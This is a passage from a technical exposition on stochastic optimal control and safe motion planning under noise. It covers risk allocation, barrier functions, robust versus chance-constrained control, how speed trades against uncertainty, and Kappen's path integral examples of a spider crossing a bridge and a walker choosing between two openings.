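Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, made the shares part of the optimisation. The upper stage of their method divides the permitted risk among the steps and limits, and the lower stage finds the best controls for the resulting back-offs. As *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) describes it, the algorithm starts from some division of the risk, solves the control problem and checks which tightened limits the solution reaches. It then moves some risk from the slack limits to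 the active ones and solves again, until the cost stops improving. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares the task to dividing a scarce resource.

Ono and Williams use the example of a race car, which can turn a corner faster on a riskier line. A driver with a fixed risk budget should go close to the wall only at the corners, where that saves time, and stay well away from it on the straights.

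To see how uneven the best margin can be, suppose that a path passes two hazards and that a metre of clearance costs $c_1$ at the first and $c_2$ at the second. At the optimum, the last bit of risk must save the same amount at both, which gives

$$d_2^2-d_1^2=2s^2\ln\frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

If the penalty per unit of clearance is ten times as large at the first hazard as at the second and the total risk is 1%, the best distances are $2.35s$ and $3.19s$, and the first hazard accounts for 93% of that risk. The planner does not treat the second hazard as worse, though an observer who measured both distances might infer that it does.

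The saving in this example is modest, about 6% of the cost with equal shares, because a small change in a Gaussian back-off changes the risk so much. The saving is larger when most limits are irrelevant. If only five of a hundred steps pass near a hazard, assigning nearly all of the 1% risk to those five reduces their back-off from 3.72 to 2.88 standard deviations. Many planners nonetheless used equal shares to keep the optimisation simple. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) lists several of these planners and replaces equal shares with optimised ones.

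### A limit for all time

With a fixed back-off at each step, a longer journey means more risk. A system that keeps moving away from the hazard can have a limit that covers all future time. Suppose that a walker at distance $d$ from the edge heads inland at a steady speed $m$, while gusts add variance $v$ per second. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of ever reaching the edge from distance $x$. A moment later the walker will be somewhere nearby, and the average of $p$ over those places must equal $p(x)$, so

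$$m\,p'+\tfrac12v\,p''=0,\qquad p(0)=1,\qquad p(\infty)=0 .$$

The solution is $p(d)=e^{-2md/v}$, and the distance that keeps the probability at $\varepsilon$ is

$$d=\frac{v}{2m}\ln\frac1\varepsilon .$$

For $v=0.04$ square metres per second, $m=0.1$ metres per second and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the required distance is 1.38 metres. A walker who doesn't push inland needs 2.08 metres for the same protection over just ten seconds, and 39 metres over an hour.

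The distance is proportional to the variance of the noise, $v$. Doubling $v$ doubles the distance to 2.76 metres, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples it. As with the width of the strip near a hazard in the last section, this is because noise moves the system more than steering does only over distances of about $v/m$. Doubling the speed of the push therefore halves the distance, whereas the one-step formula does not include speed.

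This walker ends up far inland, which is no use to someone who has to follow the coast. Suppose instead that the walker steers back at 0.1 metres per second, from either side, towards a line at distance $d$. Then the edge gets a new chance with every excursion, and the walker is certain to cross it eventually. The average time until that happens, for a walker who starts on the line, is

$$\frac{v}{m^2}\left(e^{2md/v}-1\right)-\frac dm .$$

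A line 1.38 metres inland gives 66 minutes, one 2.76 metres inland gives 46 days, and one 4.14 metres inland gives 127 years. In practice, a few metres can be as good as certainty, provided that $v$ and $m$ are right. If the true variance is twice the assumed value, the line at 4.14 metres gives about 70 hours instead of 127 years.

### Certain avoidance

As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the required distance becomes infinite. Pushing harder does not solve this, because at any top speed $M$ the chance of reaching the edge is $e^{-2Md/v}$, which is never zero. *Singular Backward SDEs for Optimal Control with State Constraints* (Lise and Touzi, 2026) states that bounded feedback cannot in general keep a system inside a region with certainty if the noise is non-degenerate, meaning that it acts in every direction.

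Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions studied the case where the push has no upper limit. In a bounded region with a smooth boundary, they allowed only policies that keep the state inside with probability one. For effort costs that grow at least as fast as the square of the push, they proved that the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation has exactly one solution that rises to infinity at the boundary, and that the slope of this solution gives an optimal policy that never lets the state leave the region.

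For quadratic effort, that policy is the one from the last section, with a push of $v/x$ at a small distance $x$ from the wall. De Angelis and Ekström (2026), in *A Class of Stochastic Control Problems with State Constraints*, solve a case that explains this formula. A walker must stay on the safe side of an edge for a further time $\tau$ and pays only for the square of the push. Now imagine a large crowd of walkers at the same spot who make no effort, and remove everyone who crosses the edge. Let $u$ be the fraction who survive:

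$$u(x,\tau)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{v\tau}}\right)-1 .$$

The lowest possible cost is proportional to $-\ln u$, and the best push is $v$ times the slope of $\ln u$. With this push, the controlled walker moves exactly as the survivors in the crowd do. Nothing pushes the survivors, but they seem to move away from the edge because most of the walkers that drifted towards it are gone. If the time is unlimited, their motion is Brownian motion conditioned never to hit zero. When $\tau$ is long, $u$ is nearly proportional to $x$, so the slope of $\ln u$ is about $1/x$ and the push is about $v/x$.

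With $v=0.04$ again, a walker 20 centimetres from the edge should push inland at 20 centimetres per second if the danger lasts indefinitely. The best speed falls to 14 centimetres per second if the danger lasts one more second, and to 0.3 centimetres per second if it lasts a tenth of a second.

This policy has no minimum clearance, so the walker may come within a millimetre of the wall, though not often. Porretta and Ricciardi (2023), in *Ergodic Problems for Second-Order Mean Field Games with State Constraints*, show that the long-run density of positions falls to zero at the wall, in proportion to the square of the distance for quadratic effort. The fraction of time the walker spends within a given distance of the wall is therefore proportional to the cube of that distance, so halving the distance divides the time by eight. Because these visits are so brief, the total effort can stay finite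 even though the push has no upper bound.

Three papers from 2026 extend the theory. De Angelis and Ekström allow forbidden regions that change with time and need not have smooth boundaries. In one of their examples, the hazard exists only for an instant, like a train that will pass a crossing at a known moment. A walker opposite the middle of the train should make no effort at first and push only after the noise has moved them to one side. Lise and Touzi allow the constraint to depend on the system's whole history instead of only its present position. Nikitin derives the formula in the last section for the push under a penalty on effort that grows more slowly than quadratically, and proves that the resulting policy is optimal.

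### Barrier functions

Engineers often enforce avoidance with a *barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. For the walker, $h$ can be the distance from the edge. Without noise, the controller permits only actions under which $h$ shrinks at a rate of at most a constant times $h$. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

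*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) extends this to noisy systems by applying the same condition to the expected rate of change of $h$, and offers a proof that the system then stays safe with probability one. Several later papers relied on this guarantee, but it is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes it with a system that has noise but no control. If a walker does nothing in steady gusts, the expected change in distance from the edge is zero, which satisfies the condition everywhere on the clifftop. Yet the walker's position after any length of time is Gaussian, so there is a nonzero probability that the walker is beyond the edge.

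The proof fails because it divides time into the intervals between successive crossings of a chosen level and carries the guarantee forward from each interval to the next. Once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any period immediately afterward, however short, so the proof cannot extend the guarantee past the first crossing.

The second construction in Clark's paper, the reciprocal barrier, limits the expected growth of a function such as $1/h$ that becomes infinite at the boundary. Its guarantee is true, and So and colleagues give a new proof. Near the boundary, the condition for $1/h$ requires an inward push of about $v/h$, which is also the optimal push for quadratic effort.

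That is twice what safety alone requires. A push of $\gamma v/h$ keeps the system from ever reaching the boundary if $\gamma$ is at least one half, as So and colleagues show. A push that grows without limit near the boundary can still fail if it grows only as $1/\sqrt h$. The threshold has a geometric explanation. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) recall in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* that when a point moves at random in $n$ dimensions, its distance $x$ from the origin behaves like a one-dimensional random motion with an outward push of $\frac{n-1}{2}\,v/x$. On a line there is no push, and the point keeps returning to the origin. In a plane the push is $v/2x$, exactly the threshold, and the point never hits the origin again, though it comes arbitrarily close. In three dimensions the push is $v/x$.

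No motor can deliver a push that grows without limit, so Wang and colleagues look for weaker conditions that guarantee safety with some probability instead of certainty. For the zero-type barrier, they quote a bound that decays exponentially with time. If $h$ starts at its maximum of 1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ten units of time is only 0.005%. Their own condition requires that $h$ not fall on average. If $h$ starts at $h_0$ and cannot exceed $c$, the probability of staying safe for any length of time is at least $h_0/c$. If $h$ starts at half its maximum, the guaranteed probability is only 50%, while most applications need a failure probability far below 1%.

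### Bounded disturbances

A limited push can guarantee safety if the disturbances are limited too. If no gust can move the walker by more than $b$, the margin has to cover the worst case, in which every gust has full strength and blows towards the edge. Engineers call this approach robust control.

For a walker who removes half of the deviation at each step, the worst possible deviation is $b(1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots)=2b$. If $b$ is two standard deviations, or $2s$, the worst case is $4s$, while a 1% limit at each step requires about $2.7s$. If the walker removes only a tenth of the deviation each time, the worst case is $20s$ and the 1% limit requires about $5.3s$. Guarding against the worst case takes more extra distance as the steering gets weaker, because it assumes that all the errors add up, when random errors partly cancel.

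Gazar, Khadiv and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic and Robust MPC for Bipedal Locomotion*, compared the two approaches on a simulated humanoid robot in a narrow hallway. To avoid the walls, the robot's centre of mass had to stay within 4 centimetres of the midline. Random disturbances moved it by up to 1.6 millimetres and changed its velocity by up to 16 millimetres per second at each planning step. They simulated 200 walks with each controller:

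- The robust controller never crossed the limit.
- The chance-constrained controller with an allowed probability of 5% crossed it in at most 5 of the 200 walks at any one moment, where the requirement permitted 10.
- With an allowed probability of 1% or less, the chance-constrained controller had no violations at the moment they checked, and its average cost was lower than the robust controller's.

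Gazar and colleagues conclude that a chance constraint can give the same safety in practice at a lower cost. However, their noise model made that result likely, because they cut off the Gaussian disturbances at two standard deviations, below the 1% back-off of 2.33 standard deviations against a single disturbance. The controller replanned every tenth of a second, so only one disturbance could act before the next plan, and none was large enough to cross the back-off. The cut-off also explains the result at 5%, because it lowers the chance of exceeding a back-off of 1.64 standard deviations to 2.9%, or about six walks in 200. The experiment does not show how the chance-constrained controller would cope with a rare, large push.

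A plan with a chance-constrained margin would be more vulnerable to a steady disturbance than one with a robust margin. Gazar and colleagues calculated the strongest disturbance that could act at every step in the worst direction without breaking the chance-constrained limit, and found that it shrinks as the plan looks further ahead. For a walker who does not correct, a 1% back-off over 16 steps covers a steady gust of only $0.58s$ per step. The choice between the two margins therefore depends largely on whether the disturbances are independent from step to step. If the model has missed a prevailing wind, the robust margin is safer, as long as the wind stays within the assumed bound.

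### When no path is safe enough

A hard requirement can leave a planner with no allowed path, whereas a penalty always leaves some best path, however bad. Suppose that a robot has to pass a pedestrian in the middle of a corridor three metres wide, and that the standard deviation of its prediction of the pedestrian's position across the corridor is $0.2\sqrt t$ metres after $t$ seconds. With a limit of 0.1%, the back-off reaches both walls after about six seconds, even if we ignore the widths of the robot and the pedestrian. A planner that looks further ahead than that may therefore have no allowed path past the pedestrian.

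Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe the *freezing robot problem*, in which a planner classifies every forward path as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. They trace the problem to planners that predict people's movements separately from the robot's. Pedestrians make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this may find no gap in a dense crowd even if its predictions are otherwise precise. In that case, a smaller back-off would not be the right remedy. Trautman and Krause instead predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so a path can count as safe because others are expected to step aside. This avoids the excessive margin but makes safety depend on the model of human cooperation, and a pedestrian looking at a phone may not step aside.

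*Frozone*, a later navigation method, still predicts each pedestrian's path separately but acts on the predictions earlier. It computes the zone where the robot might freeze or get in people's way and steers the robot around it.

Stopping is also safe only where a stationary system is out of danger. A wheeled robot in a corridor can usually wait, but a humanoid in mid-stride or a rocket in mid-ascent cannot. For such systems, the designer must decide beforehand what the system will do when no plan meets the limit. The robust controller in the hallway experiment could follow the rest of its previous plan, which remains valid as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds. If the noise is unbounded, such a plan may not exist, and the designer may have to raise the allowed probability of a violation until some path meets the limit.

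## When uncertainty calls for lower speed, and when for higher

A risk limit fixes how many standard deviations of back-off a planner must keep, but the planner can often change the size of a standard deviation by changing speed. A robot whose back-off does not fit in a corridor at its usual speed may therefore still get through at a speed where it strays less. That speed can be lower or higher than usual, depending on how the noise varies with speed.

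### Passing a drop

Suppose that a walker passes a drop along a stretch of path of length $L$ at speed $v$, without correcting for drift. Gusts add variance $A$ per second to the walker's sideways position. The passage takes $L/v$ seconds, so the gusts add $AL/v$ in total, which is less for a faster walker. The walker's strides are also noisy, and more so at higher speed. If the standard deviation of this noise is proportional to speed, its variance per second is $Bv^2$, which comes to $BvL$ over the whole passage. The total is

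$$\sigma^2=\frac{AL}{v}+BvL .$$

It is smallest at $v=\sqrt{A/B}$, where the two terms are equal. The table gives the result for a 10-metre stretch with $A=0.01$ and $B=0.0025$, in metres and seconds.

| Speed (m/s) | Variance from gusts (m²) | Variance from strides (m²) | Total (m²) | Back-off for a 0.1% risk at the end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.213 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 1.09 |
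| 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.200 | 0.213 | 1.42 |

Quadrupling the variance of the gusts doubles the best speed to 4 metres per second, whereas quadrupling the variance of the strides lowers it to 1. Both changes double the lowest possible variance, so an increase in uncertainty does not by itself determine whether to speed up or slow down.

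Steering strengthens the case for walking slowly. If the walker keeps correcting towards a line, the deviation caused by gusts settles at a level that does not depend on how long the passage takes, so hurrying only reduces the number of chances for a large deviation. Halving that number lets the walker accept twice the risk at each chance, but raising that risk from 0.05% to 0.1%, for example, reduces the back-off by only 6%. A walker who doesn't steer reduces the back-off by 29% by halving the time in the gusts. Steering also makes slowing down more effective, because the deviation caused by noisy strides settles at a level proportional to speed. Halving the speed then nearly halves the back-off.

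Measurements on a real robot fit the second term better than the first. *Formal-language-theoretic Optimal Path Planning For Accommodation of Amortized Uncertainties and Dynamic Effects* (2010) describes tests with a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance and cannot stop instantly. About 2.7% of its moves between grid squares were uncontrolled at a top speed of 0.5 miles per hour, compared with 7% at 2.25 miles per hour. Part of the increase may come from the cameras that tracked the robot, which were less accurate when it moved and repeatedly lost track of it at the higher speed. The robot then made thirty laps between two points for each of several error rates assumed in its planner. It was fastest with assumed rates of about 3% at low speed and 8% at high speed, close to the measured rates.

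### When the hazard is a low speed

An aeroplane on its landing approach has to stay above its stalling speed, below which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Speed is part of an aeroplane's state, so a stall is a hazard like a cliff, with the clearance measured in knots. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*, the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, gives a final approach speed of 1.3 times the stalling speed if the manufacturer doesn't recommend one. In turbulence, pilots often add half the gust factor, which is the amount by which gusts exceed the steady wind. With a normal approach speed of 70 knots and a gust factor of 15, they fly at 77.

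If 70 knots is 1.3 times the stalling speed, the aeroplane stalls at 54 knots. A sudden loss of 15 knots of headwind would reduce its airspeed to 55 knots from the normal 70, or to 62 from the higher speed of 77. The handbook, however, gives firmer control as the reason for the extra speed. The force on the control surfaces grows with the square of the airspeed, so at 77 knots the pilot has 21% more force available for corrections.

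On a short runway, a faster aeroplane may touch down too late or need more room to stop than there is, so the FAA handbook tells pilots to add no more than half the gust factor to their approach speed.

### Noise that grows with the command

In *Controlling the Statistics of Action*, Hamilton and Wolpert (2002) describe *command-dependent noise*, which they call signal-dependent noise. Its standard deviation grows in proportion to the size of the command. They cite experiments in which people pushed with a set force without moving, and the scatter of the force rose in proportion to its average.

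Such noise breaks certainty equivalence even when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. In the earlier example of a walker at distance $x$ from a line, the best correction was $u=-x/2$, however strong the gusts. If the correction itself misses by a random amount with standard deviation $c|u|$, the expected cost in still air becomes

$$u^2+(x+u)^2+c^2u^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=-\frac{x}{2+c^2}.$$

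With $c=0.5$ the walker should correct 44% of the deviation at each step instead of 50%, and with $c=1$ only 33%. The noise acts like an additional penalty on effort. *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2019) gives the general formula for many steps and dimensions, where the noise variance enters in the same place as the effort penalty.

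However, a controller cannot always rely on weak commands. Suppose an unstable system doubles its deviation at every step unless the controller acts. If the noise has a standard deviation above 58% of the command, the average squared deviation grows without limit whatever the gain, because weak commands don't stop the growth and strong ones add too much noise.

Command-dependent noise may also explain why people don't move as fast as they can. *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning* notes that standard models without this noise predict that a reaching hand will accelerate at full power and then brake at full power, which people typically don't do. *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning* (Harris and Wolpert, 1998) proposed that people choose the movement with the least scatter at its end, given this noise. This theory predicts the observed paths of arm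 and eye movements and the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Even this kind of noise can favour a fast start. *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* (2021) analyses a model of pointing that penalises only errors at the last time step. Without noise, there is little reason to reach the target early. With moderate noise, the best movement puts most of the effort at the beginning, presumably because that leaves time for corrections. When the noise is already large, more noise makes the hand take longer to reach the target.

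Researchers disagree about how much of the scatter in people's movements comes from noise that depends on the motor command. *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects* found differences in peak speed without matching differences in overall scatter, which suggests that some of the noise does not depend on the command. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* attributes part of the trade-off between speed and accuracy to variation in the brain's plans and finds support for this in recordings from monkeys. *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* argues that most variation in muscle force reflects how the nervous system controls movement, and that the assumption behind Harris and Wolpert's theory is therefore wrong.

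These objections are more about what causes the scatter than about whether faster movements are less accurate, a pattern also seen in other animals. In *Functional and Environmental Constraints on Prey Capture Speed in a Lizard*, lizards hunted crickets at well below their top speed, and faster attacks were less accurate in two of the three arenas. The cause still matters for a planner, because sending weaker commands may not reduce scatter that comes from the plan.

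### Reaching around obstacles

Singh, Berman and Nisky (2017), in *Stochastic Optimal Control for Modeling Reaching Movements in the Presence of Obstacles*, used a simulation to compare the drawbacks of slowing down and of keeping away from obstacles. A hand, modelled as a moving point, has to travel past circular obstacles of uncertain size in a fixed time. The standard deviation of the noise is 15% of the command. The model minimises a combination of effort and deviation from the target, while keeping the probability of missing the obstacles at or above a set level.

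One parameter in the model sets the clearance from obstacles, and another penalises variance along the path. Many combinations of the two meet the same requirement. In the solutions that Singh and colleagues call "High Clearance" (HC), the hand makes a wider detour and moves faster past the obstacles. In "Low Velocity" (LV) solutions, the hand passes closer but slowly, then speeds up to arrive on time.

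In the first comparison, both strategies have a guaranteed minimum avoidance probability of 94%. This minimum comes from Cantelli's inequality, so with Gaussian deviations the hand would avoid the obstacles far more often.

LV takes less effort when the required probability of avoiding the obstacles is low, because its path is shorter. HC takes less effort when that probability is high, because LV then has to go so slowly near the obstacles that it needs strong accelerations later. When Singh and colleagues reduced the noise to 5% of the command, LV still took less effort even at high probabilities.

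The strategy also affects the choice of route. With a required probability of about 96%, a route through a more cluttered area took three times as much effort as a more open route under LV, but only one and a half times as much under HC.

Singh and colleagues suggest that people who accept more risk tend to slow down, while cautious people make a detour. They did not test this on people, and the fixed duration affects the result. A person who can arrive late can slow down near an obstacle without rushing afterwards, which removes the main reason LV's cost rises. The two strategies also came from different settings of the search algorithm, so a mixture might have a lower cost than either.

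They add that if the noise had constant variance, avoidance would depend on clearance alone. Speed would then not change the size of each disturbance, but it would still affect how much the disturbances accumulate. A hand that passes the obstacle earlier in the movement has had less time to drift, as in the $AL/v$ term.

### Braking, damage and reserve power

Uncertainty about braking could be a reason to slow down even if speed had no effect on sideways scatter. A vehicle that brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. If a driver can see 15 metres ahead, the highest safe speed is 12.2 metres per second when $a=5$ metres per second squared, and 8.7 when $a=2.5$. A driver who plans for the better brakes but has the worse ones hits an obstacle at the edge of view at 8.7 metres per second. Planning for the average deceleration allows a speed of 10.6 metres per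 second, which still leads to a collision whenever the brakes are worse than average. With a reaction time of half a second, the two safe speeds fall to 10 and 7.5 metres per second.

Tyre grip limits cornering speed in a similar way. In experiments from *VLM-CASE* (2026), controllers that did not adapt to the road surface completed only 6 of 18 runs on snow. They succeeded at the lowest speed on each map and left the lane at every higher one. The adaptive controller slowed in each curve and had no such failures. Yet its average distance from the middle of the lane was 20 centimetres, versus about 5 for the controllers that failed. Their runs ended when they left the lane, so their averages mostly covered the easy driving before that. Comparing clearances can therefore make the less safe controller look better.

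Not knowing the road's grip is a form of model uncertainty, so a vehicle should need to slow down less as it learns. In *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulate a car that updates its estimate of friction as it drives and recomputes the fastest safe trajectory. Model uncertainty is also a reason for a robot to slow down in unfamiliar places.

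Damage is another reason. Suppose that each second of a passage costs 1, that contact has probability $p$ at any speed, and that the damage is $kv^2$, in proportion to the energy of the impact. The expected cost is $L/v+pkv^2$, and the best speed satisfies

$$v^3=\frac{L}{2pk}.$$

If contact becomes eight times as likely, the best speed halves. If contact is impossible, only the vehicle's capabilities limit its speed. Rules for industrial robots also include a speed limit based on damage. According to *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 allows some robots to touch people but limits their speed based on the robot's mass and shape and the force a person may safely receive.

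A slower system also has more capacity left for corrections. In the last section, the clearance needed for a lifetime risk limit was inversely proportional to the speed at which the walker could steer away, so a system that uses half its steering capacity to follow its path needs twice the clearance. A car cornering at the limit of its grip has none left for braking. If it takes the same corner 10% slower, cornering uses 81% of the grip, and because the two forces act at right angles, about 59% is available for braking. Similarly, a racing drone at full thrust has no extra thrust for corrections.

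*Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (Bergerhoff, Baader and colleagues, 2026) sets a race car's target speed from its measured stability instead of from estimated friction alone, so the speed also allows for inaccurate control. In tests on a real car, lap times improved by 35% over ten laps as the car adapted.

### Trading distance for speed

Slowing down can replace distance only if it reduces the deviation or movement that the distance has to cover. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance by 75%. For a walker who doesn't steer, it cuts the back-off against noisy strides by 29% but raises the back-off against gusts by 41%. In the first example, the back-off never falls below 98 centimetres, so a walker on a ledge with only 90 centimetres of clearance cannot meet the limit at any speed.

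Safety rules for robots that work beside people make the exchange explicit. For a robot moving towards a person at speed $v$, the classical rule requires a separation of

$$S=v_h\left(T+\frac va\right)+vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}+C ,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $T$ the robot's reaction time and $a$ its braking deceleration. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, and the next two are how far the robot moves. $C$ is an allowance for errors in sensing and prediction; the version in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) adds separate terms for uncertainty in the positions of the person and the robot.

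Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 25 centimetres. With these values, the robot must be 1.48 metres from the person when it moves at 1 metre per second, and 0.94 metres away at half that speed. If the person is 1 metre away, the robot may move at 0.56 metres per second, but doubling the allowance to 50 centimetres lowers the permitted speed to 0.31 metres per second. With the original allowance, even a stationary robot needs 49 centimetres of separation, because the person keeps walking. If the person is closer than that, slowing down cannot restore the separation and the robot has to move away.

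Parma and colleagues simulated three controllers for 15,000 seconds each, using the same recorded human movements. One that could only slow down along its path completed 41 laps and reached every waypoint. One that could swerve but could not slow its progress along the path completed 994 laps, but it reached only 63% of the waypoints and intruded into the operator's workspace. A controller that could do both, within a limit on how far it strayed, completed 789 laps and reached 93%. The first controller also assumed that the person was always approaching at a constant speed, while the other two used measurements of the person's acceleration, so the gap between 41 and 789 laps reflects better prediction as well as the freedom to swerve.

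## Computed examples in which only the noise changes

Parma and colleagues changed two things at once in their comparison. A computed example can change only the noise, so any change in the best policy is due to the noise.

*Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) gives an example in which noise changes the whole route instead of shifting a path by a few centimetres. A spider wants to get home to the other side of a lake, and it can either cross a narrow bridge or walk round. A sober spider takes the bridge because it is shorter. A drunk spider sways at random to the left or right and would probably fall off the bridge, so it does better to walk round.

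### Path integral control

Kappen analyses such problems with a method called *path integral control*. It starts from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the cost-to-go $J$. With the best action $u=-J'/R$ substituted, the equation contains the square of the slope $J'$, which makes it hard to solve. Kappen writes the cost-to-go as a logarithm, $J=-\lambda\ln\psi$. In one dimension, the two awkward terms become

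$$-\frac{(J')^2}{2R}+\frac{\nu}{2}J''=\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\nu-\frac{\lambda}{R}\right)\left(\frac{\psi'}{\psi}\right)^2-\frac{\lambda\nu}{2}\,\frac{\psi''}{\psi}.$$

If $\lambda=\nu R$, the squared term vanishes and a linear equation for $\psi$ remains. It describes a crowd of walkers who make no effort. The noise scatters them, and the running cost $V$ removes them at a rate $V/\lambda$. De Angelis and Ekström's crowd of survivors is a special case, in which only crossing the edge removes a walker. In general, $\psi$ is an average over the random paths of the crowd:

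$$\psi(x,t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-\frac1\lambda\Big(\phi(x_T)+\int_t^T V\,d\tau\Big)\right)\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the cost of the final position. A computer can therefore find the best action in a state as follows:

1. Simulate many random paths from that state without any steering.
2. Give each path the weight $e^{-C/\lambda}$, where $C$ is its running cost plus its final cost. A path that enters a forbidden region gets no weight.
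3. Average the first random push of every path, using these weights. The result is the best push.

The weights leave out the penalty for effort because the sampling already accounts for it, since the noise rarely produces a path that would take a lot of effort to follow.

The number $\lambda$ has the same role as temperature in physics. With $R=1$ and $\nu=0.1$, a path that costs one unit more than another gets 1/22,000 of the other path's weight, so the lowest-cost path almost entirely determines the action. With $\nu=1$, the higher-cost path gets 37% of the other's weight, and the best action is a compromise between paths.

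In several dimensions, the method works only if effort is penalized lightly in the directions where noise is strong and heavily where it is weak. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) still lists this as a key condition. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) notes that the noise must enter through the same channels as the control. If a motor applies a force, for instance, noise may disturb the velocity directly but not the position. Under the first condition, a researcher can raise the overall noise level without changing the effort penalties, but strengthening only the crosswind would also require a lower penalty on sideways effort.

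Robotics researchers now use a descendant of the method, called model predictive path integral control. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) describes how the controller samples random sequences of commands, averages them with weights based on their costs, carries out the first command of the average and repeats the process. The designer chooses the temperature and the spread of the samples, and neither has to match the physical noise. In Honda's version of the spider example, a sober spider is one with a small sampling spread. A robot may therefore keep away from obstacles even in still air if its designer chose a wide spread.

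### How drunk the spider has to be

In Kappen's calculation, the spider moves forward at a constant speed and controls only its sideways position $x$. It starts one unit of time before the lake, takes four units to pass it, and has one more to reach home at $x=0$. The bridge is 0.2 wide and centred at $x=0$, and the nearest shore is at $x=-6$. With $R=1$ and very weak noise, $\nu=0.001$, a spider that starts between the shore and the bridge heads for the bridge, and one that starts beyond the shore goes round the lake. The choice changes at $x=-6$ because both routes from there require moving six units sideways in one unit of time, either before the lake to reach the bridge or after it to reach home.

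At $\nu=0.1$, Kappen estimated the cost-to-go from 1,000 random paths for each starting position. Paths round the lake dominated the estimate, and the cost-to-go was lowest some distance beyond the shore. The spider therefore switched to the route round the lake and kept a margin from the water.

However, the exact solution of this problem gives a different answer for many starting positions. Kappen forbids the lake outright and puts no limit on effort, so a spider on the bridge can always push hard enough to stay on. The effort this takes is $\lambda=0.1$ times the negative logarithm of the chance that a spider would stay on without steering. That chance is about 5 in $10^{22}$, so the effort is about 4.9 units. A spider that starts opposite the bridge would need 36 units to go round, so it should still cross. The estimate missed this because a sample of 1,000 paths will almost never include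 one that stays on the bridge, even though one such path would outweigh all the paths round the lake.

The cost of staying on the bridge grows with the square of $\nu$ and reaches 36 at about $\nu=0.27$. Above that value, the spider opposite the bridge should go round, so Kappen's qualitative conclusion holds, but at a higher noise level. A spider with limited strength could not guarantee staying on the bridge, and if drowning is bad enough, it should change its route at a lower $\nu$.

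Kappen knew that sampling can fail. In a similar problem with an exact solution, 100,000 unguided paths gave errors of up to about 6 in the cost-to-go, while 100 paths scattered around the noise-free optima gave errors of at most about 0.1. He used the same guidance for the spider, but at $\nu=0.1$ even paths that start in the middle of the bridge soon leave it.

### Delaying the choice

A second example by Kappen shows that noise can also change when to choose a route. A walker approaches a wall with two narrow openings, at $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and will reach it after a time $T$. In Kappen's solution, the best sideways push is

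$$u=\frac1T\left(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu T}-x\right).$$

The walker heads for a weighted average of the two openings, at the speed needed to get there on time. Each opening's weight depends on the effort needed to reach it, divided by the temperature. The hyperbolic tangent is this average position. Without noise, all the weight goes to the nearer opening.

The table gives the best push for a walker at $x=0.5$, who is closer to the opening at $x=1$.

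| Time left, $T$ | No noise | $\nu=0.1$ | $\nu=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.24 | −0.13 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.52 |
| 0.1 | +5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |

With two units of time left, strong noise reverses the action. The nearer opening gets only 62% of the weight, so the average position is 0.24 and the walker at 0.5 should move back towards the middle. Over the remaining time, the noise would move an unsteered walker by about 1.4 units, more than the distance from the middle to either opening. Steering towards the right-hand opening now may be wasted effort, because the noise may carry the walker to the left-hand one. From the middle, the walker can wait and use whichever opening the noise makes easier to reach.

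Near the middle, the push is approximately $\frac xT\left(\frac1{\nu T}-1\right)$, so its direction changes at $\nu T=1$. The walker should stay near the middle while more time than $1/\nu$ is left, then start to favour one side. Kappen also applied the noisy and noise-free rules to the same sequence of random pushes, with $\nu=1$. The noise-free rule drove the walker away from the middle early on. The noisy rule used smaller pushes, kept the walker near the middle and chose an opening when about one unit of time was left.

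Early in this walk, the walker is keeping both openings available, though an observer who saw only that part might think it was aiming at the solid wall between them. Its distance from the solid wall at that point is a poor measure of how safe the policy is.

### A car among obstacles

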